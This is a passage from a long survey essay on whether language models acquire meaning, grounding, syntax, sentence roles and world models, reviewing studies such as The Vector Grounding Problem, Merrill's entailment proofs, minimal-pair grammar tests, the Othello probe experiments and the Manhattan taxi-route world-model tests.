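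An octopus might therefore work out which object was the coconut without anyone telling him, but only if he came ashore. The matching experiments supply pictures as well as words, and the pictures determine what the pattern of words has to fit. Text alone doesn't determine this. An old objection, which *The Vector Grounding Problem* traces back to 1928, is that mappings between two sets of things are trivially easy to find, so a pattern by itself represents far too much. The exceptions may be words like "and" and "or", whose meaning plausibly consists only in the relations that make up such a pattern.

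### Connections made by training

*The Vector Grounding Problem*, by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, argues that a model needs more than structure, but that many models have what else is needed. The paper first circulated in 2023 and appeared in its final version in February 2026. Its title adapts Harnad's phrase to networks that compute with lists of numbers, or vectors, instead of symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière take their account of meaning from philosophers who study how a brain state can be about anything, and this account sets two conditions.

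To represent a thing, a state must carry information about it. This is not enough, because smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire does not misrepresent anything. Evolution, learning or training must also have kept the state *because* it carried that information. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution kept them because detecting edges was useful. When one of these cells fires in the absence of an edge, it misrepresents what is there.

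Language models meet the first condition indirectly, because people who live in the world wrote the text and the world shaped what they wrote. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also come only from what others have said or written. The other condition is harder to meet, because training a model to predict the next word rewards it for predicting words correctly, not for being right about the world.

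Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's internal states can come to represent facts through the later training that turns the model into a chatbot. Workers rank the model's answers by how truthful, helpful and harmless they are. Engineers train a second model to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. This training keeps internal states that help the model give true answers, because those states carry information about the facts. When such a state leads to a false answer, the state misrepresents the facts.

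However, a worker who wrongly believes that the 6.15 leaves from platform 4 will give "Platform 6" a low rating. Training therefore arguably selects for agreement with the workers, which favours true answers only when the workers know the truth. Mollo and Millière point out that a state can have the function of tracking something and still be wrong much of the time, as when a nervous animal keeps detecting predators that aren't there. That is true, but the dispute is over whether the state's function is to track the facts or the workers' opinions. Their case is stronger when the reward depends on something other than opinion, such as whether a piece of code runs.

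Human feedback is also more than the text alone that Bender and Koller had in mind. The best version of this argument is therefore a defence of chatbots, and making it means conceding much of the case against learning from text alone. The only part that concerns prediction alone is more tentative. In a blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière suggest that a model trained to predict legal moves in a board game may keep track of the position because doing so helps it predict the next move.

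They don't think that adding cameras or a body would be enough. If a model learned to continue recordings of everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, it would connect the word "football" with the sight of matches and the act of kicking a ball, but it would still only be predicting recordings. By the same reasoning, attaching a language model to a robot makes no difference unless success in the world shapes what the model learns. They accept that some recent robots learn this way.

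Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Mollo and Millière that a connection to things is the only kind of grounding that bears on the problem, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) emphasizes the text itself more, arguing that people's practice of referring to things has left traces in the relations among words, and that training may turn these into stable numerical relations inside a model. A reader of the blog post asked how a trained model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, whose settings engineers also choose because they work. Mollo and Millière could reply that the difference may be smaller than one would like, since on their account a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding anything.

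### What an ideal learner could extract

William Merrill and various colleagues have tried to prove how much meaning a learner could get from text if it learned perfectly.

Programmers write assertions, which are lines of code that check whether two expressions have the same value. They normally expect the check to pass, so each assertion is a clue to what the expressions mean. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) ask whether a learner could learn to tell which expressions have the same value if it could request any finite number of these checks and always got a correct answer.

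The missing knowledge can be learned from text alone if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one has the same value as the target expression, and labels the target with the position of the first match. "2+6" and "8" then get the same label and "2+7" gets a different one, even though the learner has no concept of numbers.

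When values depend on context, the learner may fail. Suppose each program in some language compares a number n with a secret number M and reports whether n is smaller. The learner tries 1, then 10, then a million, and the answer is always yes. M could be a million and one, or infinite, and no finite number of yeses will settle which. A similar problem arises in English with "There is a number. A million is less than it."

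This result is less bad for language models than it sounds. A person restricted to the same questions would fail too. The failure also depends on the numbers having no upper limit. If the limit were a million, the learner could find M in about 20 questions by halving the range each time. The proof also requires a learner that never makes a mistake, whereas people often misunderstand each other. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language, although they suspect it is harder than code.

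Merrill's next result is about entailment, which holds between two sentences when one can't be true unless the other is. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, begin with a very crude speaker, who picks at random from the sentences he believes to be true. Suppose he has no cats, one cat or two, with equal probability, and can say only "I have two cats", "I have a cat" (meaning at least one) or "I have no cats". If he has two cats, two of these sentences are true and he says each half the time. Otherwise, only one is true. He utters two sentences and may repeat himself:

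| What he says | Probability |
|---|---|
| I have two cats. I have two cats. | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| I have two cats. I have a cat. | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| I have a cat. I have a cat. | 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2) = 5/12 |
| I have a cat. I have two cats. | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |

According to the theorem, x entails y exactly when the text xy is as probable as the text xx. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat" because following the first sentence with the second is as probable as repeating the first, at 1/12. "I have a cat" doesn't entail "I have two cats", because following it with "I have two cats" has a probability of 1/12, while repeating it has a probability of 5/12. Someone who had read enough of this man's conversation could work this out from the text alone.

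Real people don't talk like that, so the proof goes on to a more cooperative speaker based on Grice's maxims, who weighs how much a text tells the listener against the effort of producing it. For such speakers, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. The left side compares how often speakers who have said x go on to say y with how often they stop. Say that people who have mentioned their two cats add "I have a cat" once for every 1,000 times they stop there, and that people who have said "I have a cat" repeat it equally rarely. Both additions tell the listener nothing, the ratios match, and the test reports an entailment. If people who have said "I have a dog" add "I have a cat" once for every 20 times they stop, the ratios differ and it doesn't.

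Merrill and colleagues estimate that, if it relies on counting sentences, the test needs about ten billion sentences to work for sentences of four words, roughly what GPT-3 learned from, and ten million times as many for sentences of ten words. A model that generalises well could need less text. But the proof also assumes that people say what they believe and avoid saying what is already clear. On the truthfulness of text, Rapaport quotes the question of whether you are more likely to come across the phrase "pigs fly" or "pigs walk".

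Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to the largest Llama 2, using pairs of ordinary sentences that people had labelled. It picked out the entailments well above chance, and on these sentences models that predicted text better did better. But it worked backwards. An entailed sentence should be an unlikely thing to say next, because it adds nothing, and the models usually found it *more* likely. (Sentences that turned on "and" and "or" were an exception, and followed the theory.)

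The problem seems to be the assumption that speakers cooperate by avoiding redundancy. In samples of news, books, reviews and reference articles, between about 0.2 and 1.9 per cent of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them. By a conservative estimate, speakers who avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence about once in 100,000 sentences. Real writers are often redundant, for example when they explain something.

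The models' probabilities contain information about entailment, but the theorem doesn't explain how it got there. It may be there simply because writers tend to stay on one subject, and a sentence that follows from another is usually on the same subject. Merrill and colleagues checked that their test beat one based on sentence length, but that wouldn't rule out this explanation. Entailment also doesn't settle what words refer to. If everybody swapped the words "cat" and "dog" tomorrow, "I have two cats" would still entail "I have a cat".

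### Can a model mean anything by its words?

A model could acquire the meanings of words by any of these routes and still mean nothing by them. Representing a writer's intentions would help it predict what comes next. For example, a letter that opens with a complaint about a cancelled train will probably ask for a refund. Jacob Andreas has described language models as models of agents, and Mandelkern and Linzen cite him for the idea that models could, and increasingly do, learn to represent communicative intentions in this way. If so, a model could be good at modelling a speaker. But representing an intention is different from having it, just as a novelist can describe a murderer's intention to kill without sharing it.

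Piantadosi and Hill think models may have intentions in two senses. In the first sense, a speaker intends something if the words express an internal state with that meaning. They think this kind of intention follows from their account of conceptual roles. In the second, a speaker chooses words to achieve something. They think large models probably plan ahead implicitly, though less well than people do.

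A model that chose its words so that the traveller would catch her train would have a goal, but this would still fall short of speaker meaning in Grice's sense. A speaker must also intend the listener to recognise what he is trying to do, and the model might have no view about whether the traveller recognised its goal. Human clerks may not have such a view most of the time either.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* uses the lack of intentions to reach a stronger conclusion, that a model's sentences don't even have their ordinary literal meaning. This seems too strong. When a station's automatic system announces a train at platform 6, it assembles the sentence from a database, and nobody forms an intention about that particular announcement. If there is no train at platform 6, the announcement is still false. A defender of the paper can reply that the railway company set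 up the system to inform people. Companies that sell chatbots can say something similar, but they have much less idea what the output will be.

Assertion is a middle case. Asserting something means presenting it as true, which usually makes the speaker answerable for it. Lederman and Mahowald ask in the title of their 2024 paper whether language models are more like libraries or like librarians. A library contains millions of statements without asserting them, but a librarian who tells you the wrong closing time has made a mistake. If Mollo and Millière are right about training for truthfulness, a chatbot can also make mistakes in a way that a library can't. Whether it is answerable for them is a separate question, since users who want redress will go to the company.

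Some recent work questions whether models should be judged by human standards. In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) argues that theories descended from Grice make assumptions about people that don't fit predictive systems well, and he prefers theories that treat speakers as choosing the most effective utterance. He also reports Reto Gubelmann's view that meaning rests on the norms of a community's practice, which leave traces in text that a model can learn. On that view, a model that withdraws a statement when someone refutes it, and doesn't go on to contradict itself, does much of what assertion requires. A critic will say that following a norm is not the same as being bound by it, but would need to explain what being bound adds without assuming that only a person can be bound.

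Another question is which part of a system would have the intention. Mollo and Millière ask a similar question about content in their post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They note that many current systems combine one or more language models with memory, planning and other programs, and they ask which part of such a system has states with content. If a travel assistant stores a plan to get someone to Vancouver, looks up the timetable and then prints "Platform 6", the best candidate for an intention may be the stored plan rather than the network that chose the words. SHRDLU also stored plans, but its goals concerned blocks, and none was to get the user to believe anything.

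## Whether language models have syntax and sentence meaning

The numbered argument rules out only programs that lack syntax and semantics. PARRY clearly lacked both, but language models may have learned a grammar from text, and researchers can test this in several ways.

### Keys and cabinets

The usual test compares two sentences that differ in a single element:

- *The keys to the cabinet are on the table.*
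- *The keys to the cabinet is on the table.*

Linguists call this a minimal pair. The researcher calculates the probability a model assigns to each sentence, and credits the model with the rule if the grammatical one is more probable. In this pair, the result mostly depends on whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The noun next to the verb is the singular "cabinet", so a program that relied on neighbouring words would choose "is".

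In an early study, *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) tested whether an older type of network could learn subject-verb agreement. The networks learned it fairly well when trained on it directly, but made far more mistakes when trained only to predict words, and the researchers concluded that prediction alone was not enough. Later models have overturned that conclusion. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) treats agreement as a task current models already handle well, and includes it only as a check on its other measurements.

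A model could still choose the right verb for "keys" without having the agreement rule, simply because "keys" and "are" occurred together very often in its training data. To exclude this, *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) replaces the subject with an invented noun, "wug" or "wugs", and puts up to three distracting nouns between it and the verb. The paper concludes that models have learned more than which words occur together. But the subject is always the first noun in these sentences, so a model that made every verb agree with the first noun would also pass.

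*Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) blocks that shortcut by placing one noun before the subject and another after it, as in "Near the cabinets the key by the doors is". The researchers trained small networks on texts that varied in how predictably particular subjects went with particular verbs. When the other nouns differed in number from the subject, networks trained on unpredictable pairings did badly, while those trained on highly predictable ones scored close to 100 per cent. Networks may therefore learn grammar from the statistics of word pairs, which sceptics usually present as the alternative to grammar.

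*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models struggle with agreement in complex sentences that people also find hard, and suggests that the models may rely on many specific patterns instead of one general rule. That may be right, but these mistakes alone can't show it. People also make a verb agree with a noun that comes between it and its subject, and nobody concludes that English speakers lack the rule.

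### Asking a model, or measuring it

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) used a more direct method in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, was grammatically correct in English, and repeated each question ten times. The models were right 57 per cent of the time. They answered yes to three quarters of the questions, did no better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences, and often changed their answers when a sentence was repeated. People who judged the same sentences did far better. Dentella and colleagues argue that anyone who has learned a rule should recognise violations of it consistently, so they see no reason to treat such models as theories of human language.

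*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the disputed point, and compared the probabilities the models gave to each. The models now scored at or near the maximum on everything except centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another. One ungrammatical example begins "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired" and ends "was stolen later", but lacks the verb saying that the athlete won the trophy. People also do badly on centre embedding, with 47 per cent correct.

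Hu and colleagues also found that the original comparison had not been quite fair. The people had to press one of two keys, while the models could answer however they liked. Given the same instructions as the people, the two older models still did little better than chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people. (Dentella's group had put its sentences online, so the newer models may have seen them in training.)

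The methods disagree partly because a judgment requires more than grammar. The model must also apply the phrase "grammatically correct" as intended and answer no when a sentence is ungrammatical. A four-year-old can speak in good sentences without being able to say whether a sentence is grammatical. Judgment scores also vary a lot between constructions. In *Explain-then-Process* (2025), scores for subject-verb agreement run from 98 to 100 per cent, but some scores for words like "every" and "at least" are as low as about 55 per cent.

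Probabilities have a problem of their own, because they depend on what a sentence says as well as on its grammar. Dentella's side replied that if probability reflected grammar, there should be a cut-off with the grammatical sentences above it and the ungrammatical ones below, and that people don't need a second sentence for comparison. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why there is no such cut-off. Suppose that writers choose a message m, and that they make an error with a small probability ε, picking from K possible errors. Then, roughly:

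P(correct sentence) = (1 − ε) × P(m)

P(same sentence with one error) = (1 − ε) × (ε / K) × P(m)

Dividing the first by the second gives K / ε. The probability of the message cancels out, which is the reason for using a pair. If writers make an error once in 100 sentences and there are ten possible errors, the correct sentence is 1,000 times as probable as the faulty one, however odd the message.

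When two sentences are unrelated, their probabilities reflect differences in message as well as grammar. GPT-2 gives a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", because people seldom write about more than one moon. When the researchers pooled thousands of sentences and tried five ways of scoring them, a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one at most three times in four. The same models chose correctly in about 80 per cent of matched pairs.

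Dentella's group showed that some models from 2022 and 2023 were bad at judging whether sentences were grammatical, but this doesn't show that the models had no syntax. A conversation partner rarely has to make such judgments. A station clerk needs grammar to distinguish "the train to Vancouver" from "the train from Vancouver", but he doesn't need to consider whether the traveller's English is correct.

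### Looking inside

A network turns each sentence into long lists of numbers, and researchers can examine these directly. A probe is a simple program that tries to read some property of the sentence from the numbers. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used about the simplest kind there is:

1. Run many grammatical and ungrammatical sentences through the model and record the list of numbers, x, at the end of each.
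2. Average the lists for the grammatical sentences, average those for the ungrammatical ones, and subtract the second average from the first. This gives a direction, θ.
3. Take a new sentence and compute θ · x, which measures how far its list points in that direction. If the result is positive, classify the sentence as grammatical.

They fitted a probe of this kind to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on 67 other sets of sentences. It worked on 13 per cent of the sets in the smallest of 25 models and on 94 per cent in the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. In a further experiment, probes detected the problem at the word where a sentence went wrong but not at the word before.

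To test whether the probe was merely detecting improbable sentences, Li and Kim fitted some probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would then have learned to treat improbable sentences as grammatical. Accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. However, the direction partly reflects properties other than grammar. Probes fitted to one kind of grammatical error worked on 56 per cent of the grammar tests and 11 per cent of tests for other properties, such as whether an event was plausible.

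A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Its probes looked for the grammatical links between words, but their success at recovering these links did not predict how well a model did on minimal pairs. On three of four difficult tests, the probe's finding the crucial link coincided with the model's choosing the right sentence only 40 to 60 per cent of the time in most models.

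To find out whether a model uses the information, a researcher has to change it. Suppose certain numbers inside a model seem to record whether the subject is singular or plural. The researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinet", copies those numbers, and pastes them in while the model is processing "The keys to the cabinet". If the model now prefers "is", it was using the numbers to choose the verb. If it still prefers "are", the probe had found a by-product that the model doesn't use for that choice. Pasting in other numbers should not switch the verb. According to Li and Kim, studies of individual grammatical rules have traced models' preferences to a small number of units, which suggests that models use at least some of the grammatical information they contain.

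*Learning from Context* (2026) changes "key" to "keys" in "The key near the cabinets is still here" but keeps the model's other inputs the same, including a noisy trace of the old verb. The model therefore has to follow the new subject despite direct evidence for "is". It gets credit only if it is right with both subjects, so it can't score by always preferring the same verb.

### Languages that nobody could speak

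Noam Chomsky and others have objected that language models would learn any pattern, including those of languages no human could acquire. Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small GPT-2 models on English text and on versions of it altered to make impossible languages. Some versions shuffled the words at random, and others used rules that depend on counting word positions, which linguists think no human language has. The models had more difficulty learning the impossible languages than English.

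Later work has weakened this result. *Anything Goes?* (2025) extends the comparison to other languages and finds that models do tend to learn real languages better than impossible ones, but with no clean boundary between the two. Russian, Turkish and Arabic were all harder for the models than a version of English with the words shuffled in groups of three. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) finds that each real language is about as difficult as its own impossible variants, so difficulty for a model may depend more on the starting language than on whether people could learn the variant. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that Kallini's models learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English, and that the hardest one had random word order, which is unsurprisingly hard to predict.

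*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a clear difference in the other direction. A small GPT-2 finished training with an average prediction error of 0.83 on natural language, 1.63 on a version with an artificial rule for negation, and 1.81 on a reversed version. But the researchers trained only one model on each, so chance may account for some of the gap.

The critics probably have the stronger case, but the dispute matters less here than it does to linguists. A learner that can pick up non-human grammars is a poor model of a child, but it may still have learned English grammar. Winograd could presumably have given SHRDLU's parser a rule that counted words, and nobody would have concluded from the parser's ability to apply it that SHRDLU had no syntax.

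### Who did what to whom

A model could have all of this and still not represent who did what to whom. Sentence meaning includes the roles that people and things play in an event, and grammar often determines those roles. "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author was saved by the lawyer" describe the same event. "The author saved the lawyer" uses the same words as the first sentence but describes a different event.

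Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, ran 94 sets of such sentences through four models trained only to predict words. They compared the lists of numbers with which the models represented each sentence. In all four models, "The lawyer saved the author" was closer to "The author saved the lawyer" than to "The author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning. People rated the two sentences with the same meaning as more similar.

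Overall similarity is a crude measure, so this result is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. A model's responses to two sentences can be similar overall and still differ in a part that records who did what to whom. Denning and colleagues looked for these roles in smaller parts of the network, using 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions. They included awkward ones like "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man", so that a simple rule about word order could not identify the roles. They found little sign of roles in the lists of numbers. But in BERT, a model from 2018, some of the attention heads, components that control how much each word draws on the others, identified the roles well whatever the construction. BERT therefore had information about roles, but that information affected its overall response less than it does in people.

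A brain-imaging study that Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, covered in November makes a similar comparison with neural activity. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, scanned 30 people as they read 108 sentences. Many of these shared most of their words but swapped the roles, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". The researchers calculated how alike the brain activity was for each pair of sentences, and checked whether different ways of representing the sentences gave the same pattern. For the 918 pairs with similar wording, the correlations in the brain's language areas were:

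| How the sentences were compared | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Five transformer models (the design behind current chatbots) | −0.045 |
| Similarity ratings by other people | about 0 |
| A graph of the relations in the sentence | 0.047 |
| Word meanings sorted by role | 0.070 |

Fodor and colleagues conclude that the brain is sensitive to roles in a way that the transformers' representations are not, at least for sentences like these. The pattern is fairly convincing, but the correlations are tiny. The third row is also odd, because people's own ratings of the sentences matched brain activity no better than chance. That is no reason to think the raters didn't know who brought what to whom. The researchers suspect that the rating task, which showed people many similar pairs side by side, changed how they answered.

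The best match in the table also depended on a language model. As Dolan explains, the researchers used GPT-4 to label which words named the agent, the thing moved and so on, before sorting the word meanings by role. GPT-4 could hardly have done this without working out who did what to whom. *When word order matters* says, in its reply to reviewers, that its results do not show that transformers fail to represent roles. It adds that GPT-4's ratings of how similar the sentences were agreed closely with people's.

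The study is therefore evidence about how models arrange information, not about whether they have it. Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, warns against the opposite mistake, made by some researchers, of taking similarities between models and brains as a sign that both work in the same way. Similar representations do not by themselves identify a mechanism.

A model can have information about a sentence's meaning and not use it. Researchers found in 2025 that models sometimes answer from the grammatical template of a question while ignoring its words. For example, a model that had learned to answer questions of the form "Where is such a place?" with the name of a country might name a country in reply to nonsense with the same structure. PARRY had the reverse problem, since it picked out content words and skipped the grammar that connected them. The 2025 finding is a reason not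 to rely on a model's grasp of meaning, but a grammatical template can mislead a model only if the model can detect it.

### Aeroplanes and birds

Some linguists think most of these tests can't show what a language model knows. *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models* (Callegari and Simonsen 2026) relies on the distinction between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker does with it. Linguists designed their tests to reveal human competence. Models don't learn language as people do and, according to the paper, have no competence in the human sense, so a good score shows only how a model performs and can't explain how people do the same task.

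The objection is right that similar scores don't imply similar minds. When a child chooses "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", linguists already have reasons to think she hasn't memorised billions of sentences, but they don't have those reasons for a model. If a human judgment task can't show that a model has competence, though, then the failures in Dentella's results can't show that it lacks competence.

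The argument against conversational programs requires a program to have syntax, but not to acquire it as a child does or store it as a brain does. SHRDLU's grammar, for example, was nothing like a child's. A model meets this requirement if it connects the right subject to the right verb, even with new words and in constructions where shortcuts fail. Researchers can also examine a model's internal representations, so that they don't have to rely on the inference from human tests. Denning and colleagues argue that these representations are closer to competence than answers are, because they don't depend on how a question is worded. Intervening on the representations also shows whether the model's output depends on the grammar.

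The evidence so far suggests that today's models have syntax, so the argument can't rule them out as it does PARRY. The case for sentence meaning is good but less complete. Models can work out roles, but much of the internal evidence comes from small or old models, and it is unclear how reliably current ones use those roles in a long conversation.

One experiment could come close to settling whether language models have syntax and sentence meaning. Researchers would give a current model sentences with invented words, such as "The wug blicked the dax", in active, passive and more awkward forms, so that only the grammar shows who did what. They would find the internal state that marks the wug as the one who acted and change it to mark the dax. Then they would ask the model who blicked whom, who might owe an apology, and what the wug should do next. If all these answers changed together and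 answers about anything else stayed the same, the model would have a grammar that determines how it interprets the sentence. If the answers changed only for familiar constructions, or if only the answer to the first question changed, the model would have a collection of useful heuristics, and critics would be right that its grammar is mostly superficial.

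## Whether language models build a model of the world, and whether it is grounded

Following a conversation takes more than working out who did what to whom. Suppose the traveller says she is catching the 6.15, then that it is running twenty minutes late. A clerk who follows her will conclude that she has until 6.35, and will drop that conclusion if she adds that she misread the board. To do this he needs a world model, an internal representation of a situation that he can update and draw conclusions from. Worden quotes a similar definition from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who asks for representations that are "persistent, stable, updatable".

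A world model doesn't have to be grounded. Someone with a map of an imaginary country can plan a route across it, and a detour if a bridge is down, even though the map isn't connected to any real place. So a language model might represent situations well even if its representations aren't connected to anything real.

### The Othello board

Othello is a game for two players, who take turns to place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs across the board, which a list of moves doesn't state. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested whether a network would work out the board from such lists:

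1. They trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of random legal moves. It had a vocabulary of 60 symbols, one for each square on which a player can move. Nobody gave it the rules or any sign that the symbols stood for places on a board.
2. They asked it for the next move in games it had not seen. Its first choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.
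3. To rule out memorisation, they trained another network without any game that began with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.
4. They fitted probes that used the numbers inside the network to say whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong about 25 per cent of the time or more on an untrained network.
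5. They chose a square and adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe reported something different there, such as a black disc instead of a white one. They repeated the change in each later layer, because information about the original board would otherwise have leaked back in.
6. They compared the moves the network now predicted with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. It made an average of 0.12 errors per position. Its predictions before the change would have contained 2.68.

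Li and colleagues repeated the last two steps with positions that could never arise in legal play, and the average fell to 0.06 errors. The network can't have learned the right moves for those positions from examples of them in training. They conclude that the network keeps a representation of the board and uses that representation to predict moves.

The successful probes were small neural networks, so they may have computed part of the board state instead of just reading it from the network. Simpler probes got at least a fifth of the squares wrong. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) re-examined the same network and found that a simple probe works if it looks for the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent, rather than for black and white discs.

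The network received only form, in Bender and Koller's sense, and it recovered the structure of the Othello game that the form described. It still couldn't have recognized a physical Othello set.

### Taxi directions from an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". When a network trained on shortest routes was given new pairs of places, nearly every turn it suggested was legal, and 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible. A probe could also read the taxi's current intersection from the network 91 per cent of the time.

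A program's ability to produce legal next steps can be poor evidence that it has a world model. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random and stores nothing about the board will make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because the columns are rarely full.

They therefore used a stricter test. If two different routes have brought a taxi to the same intersection, and it is going to the same destination, the network should allow the same onward routes in both cases. The network trained on shortest routes did so only 10 per cent of the time. (The test is severe, since it samples 30 onward routes and a single disagreement counts as failure.)

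Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that a network's routes implied, adding a false street only when a route made no sense without one. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Random mistakes don't explain this, because when the researchers added mistakes to correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

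The faults mattered once the taxi had to take detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 per cent of the turns with random legal ones, the network trained on shortest routes completed 69 per cent of its journeys. When they replaced 10 per cent, it completed fewer than one in ten.

They ran the same tests on Li and colleagues' Othello networks, including a second one that Li's group had trained on championship games. The results go a long way towards explaining why the two groups disagree:

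| What the network learned from | First choice of next step is legal | Treats the same situation alike | Finishes legally when half its steps are replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | nearly 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Random taxi routes | nearly 100% | 50% | 97% |
| Championship Othello games | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| Random Othello games | 99.99% | 98% | 99% |

Good players and efficient drivers seldom get into odd situations, so a network trained on their games or routes gets few examples of them. The networks trained on random sequences also had far more data, but this probably isn't the main reason they did better. A much larger taxi network trained on 31 million nearly shortest routes did about as badly as the one trained on 2.9 million shortest routes.

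The design of the networks may explain some of the failure. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi experiment with 48 layers instead of 12 and found substantial gains, but widening the layers hardly helped. It also avoided test journeys that needed longer planning than the training data did, because a network can fail on those even with a good map. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still uses the taxi test, on the grounds that it exposes broken routes that are hard to detect one step at a time.

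### Orbits without gravity

Kepler described the orbits of the planets accurately, and Newton later found a law that explained them and also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could take the same step. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions in new cases.

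The right answer was Newton's law, which makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

One of the formulas they recovered was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. They tried five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them correct. A simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from the same data, so the examples did not cause the failure.

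A small planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the network may have had no way to learn that mass. But Vafa and colleagues also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the resulting formula was still nonsense. Like Kepler, the network had apparently learned to predict how orbits continue without learning about forces.

They also gave a small version of the test to three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. But all three models could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so the test shows only that these 2025 models failed to see where it applied.

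In the same paper's Othello experiments, a network trained to draw the board often put discs in the wrong places but still drew a board with the right set of legal moves. The researchers suggest that it recovers "enough of" the board for its task. However, their own figures show that a network can learn more than that by predicting moves, and that what it learns helps with a different question. A network of the type used in language models learned to identify which colour had more discs with 96 per cent accuracy if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75 per cent if it had not.

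### What would count as a world model

Li and colleagues show that a network trained only on sequences can represent a situation and use that representation. Vafa and two groups of colleagues show that nearly perfect prediction doesn't prove a network has done so. These findings seem contradictory only if one assumes that a network either has a world model or lacks one.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world, "ideally a homomorphism", meaning that changes in the representation match changes in the thing represented. For example, if a move turns one board into another, the network's representation of the first board should turn into its representation of the second. In practice, then, a system has a model of something to the extent that it treats the same situation alike however it arose, tells different situations apart, and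 still does both when it faces new questions or unexpected events.

By that criterion, the network trained on random Othello games has a good model of the board, at least for finding legal moves. The one trained on shortest taxi routes has a very poor model of Manhattan. It has memorised routes to almost everywhere, but it fails when a road is closed.

Different words can describe the same situation. "The 6.15 is running twenty minutes late" and "the 6.15 now leaves at 6.35" should lead to the same answers about whether there is time for coffee. Vafa and colleagues tested something similar in 2024 with puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same possibilities open, it consistently gave both sets the same answers about what could be said next in only 21 per cent of cases.

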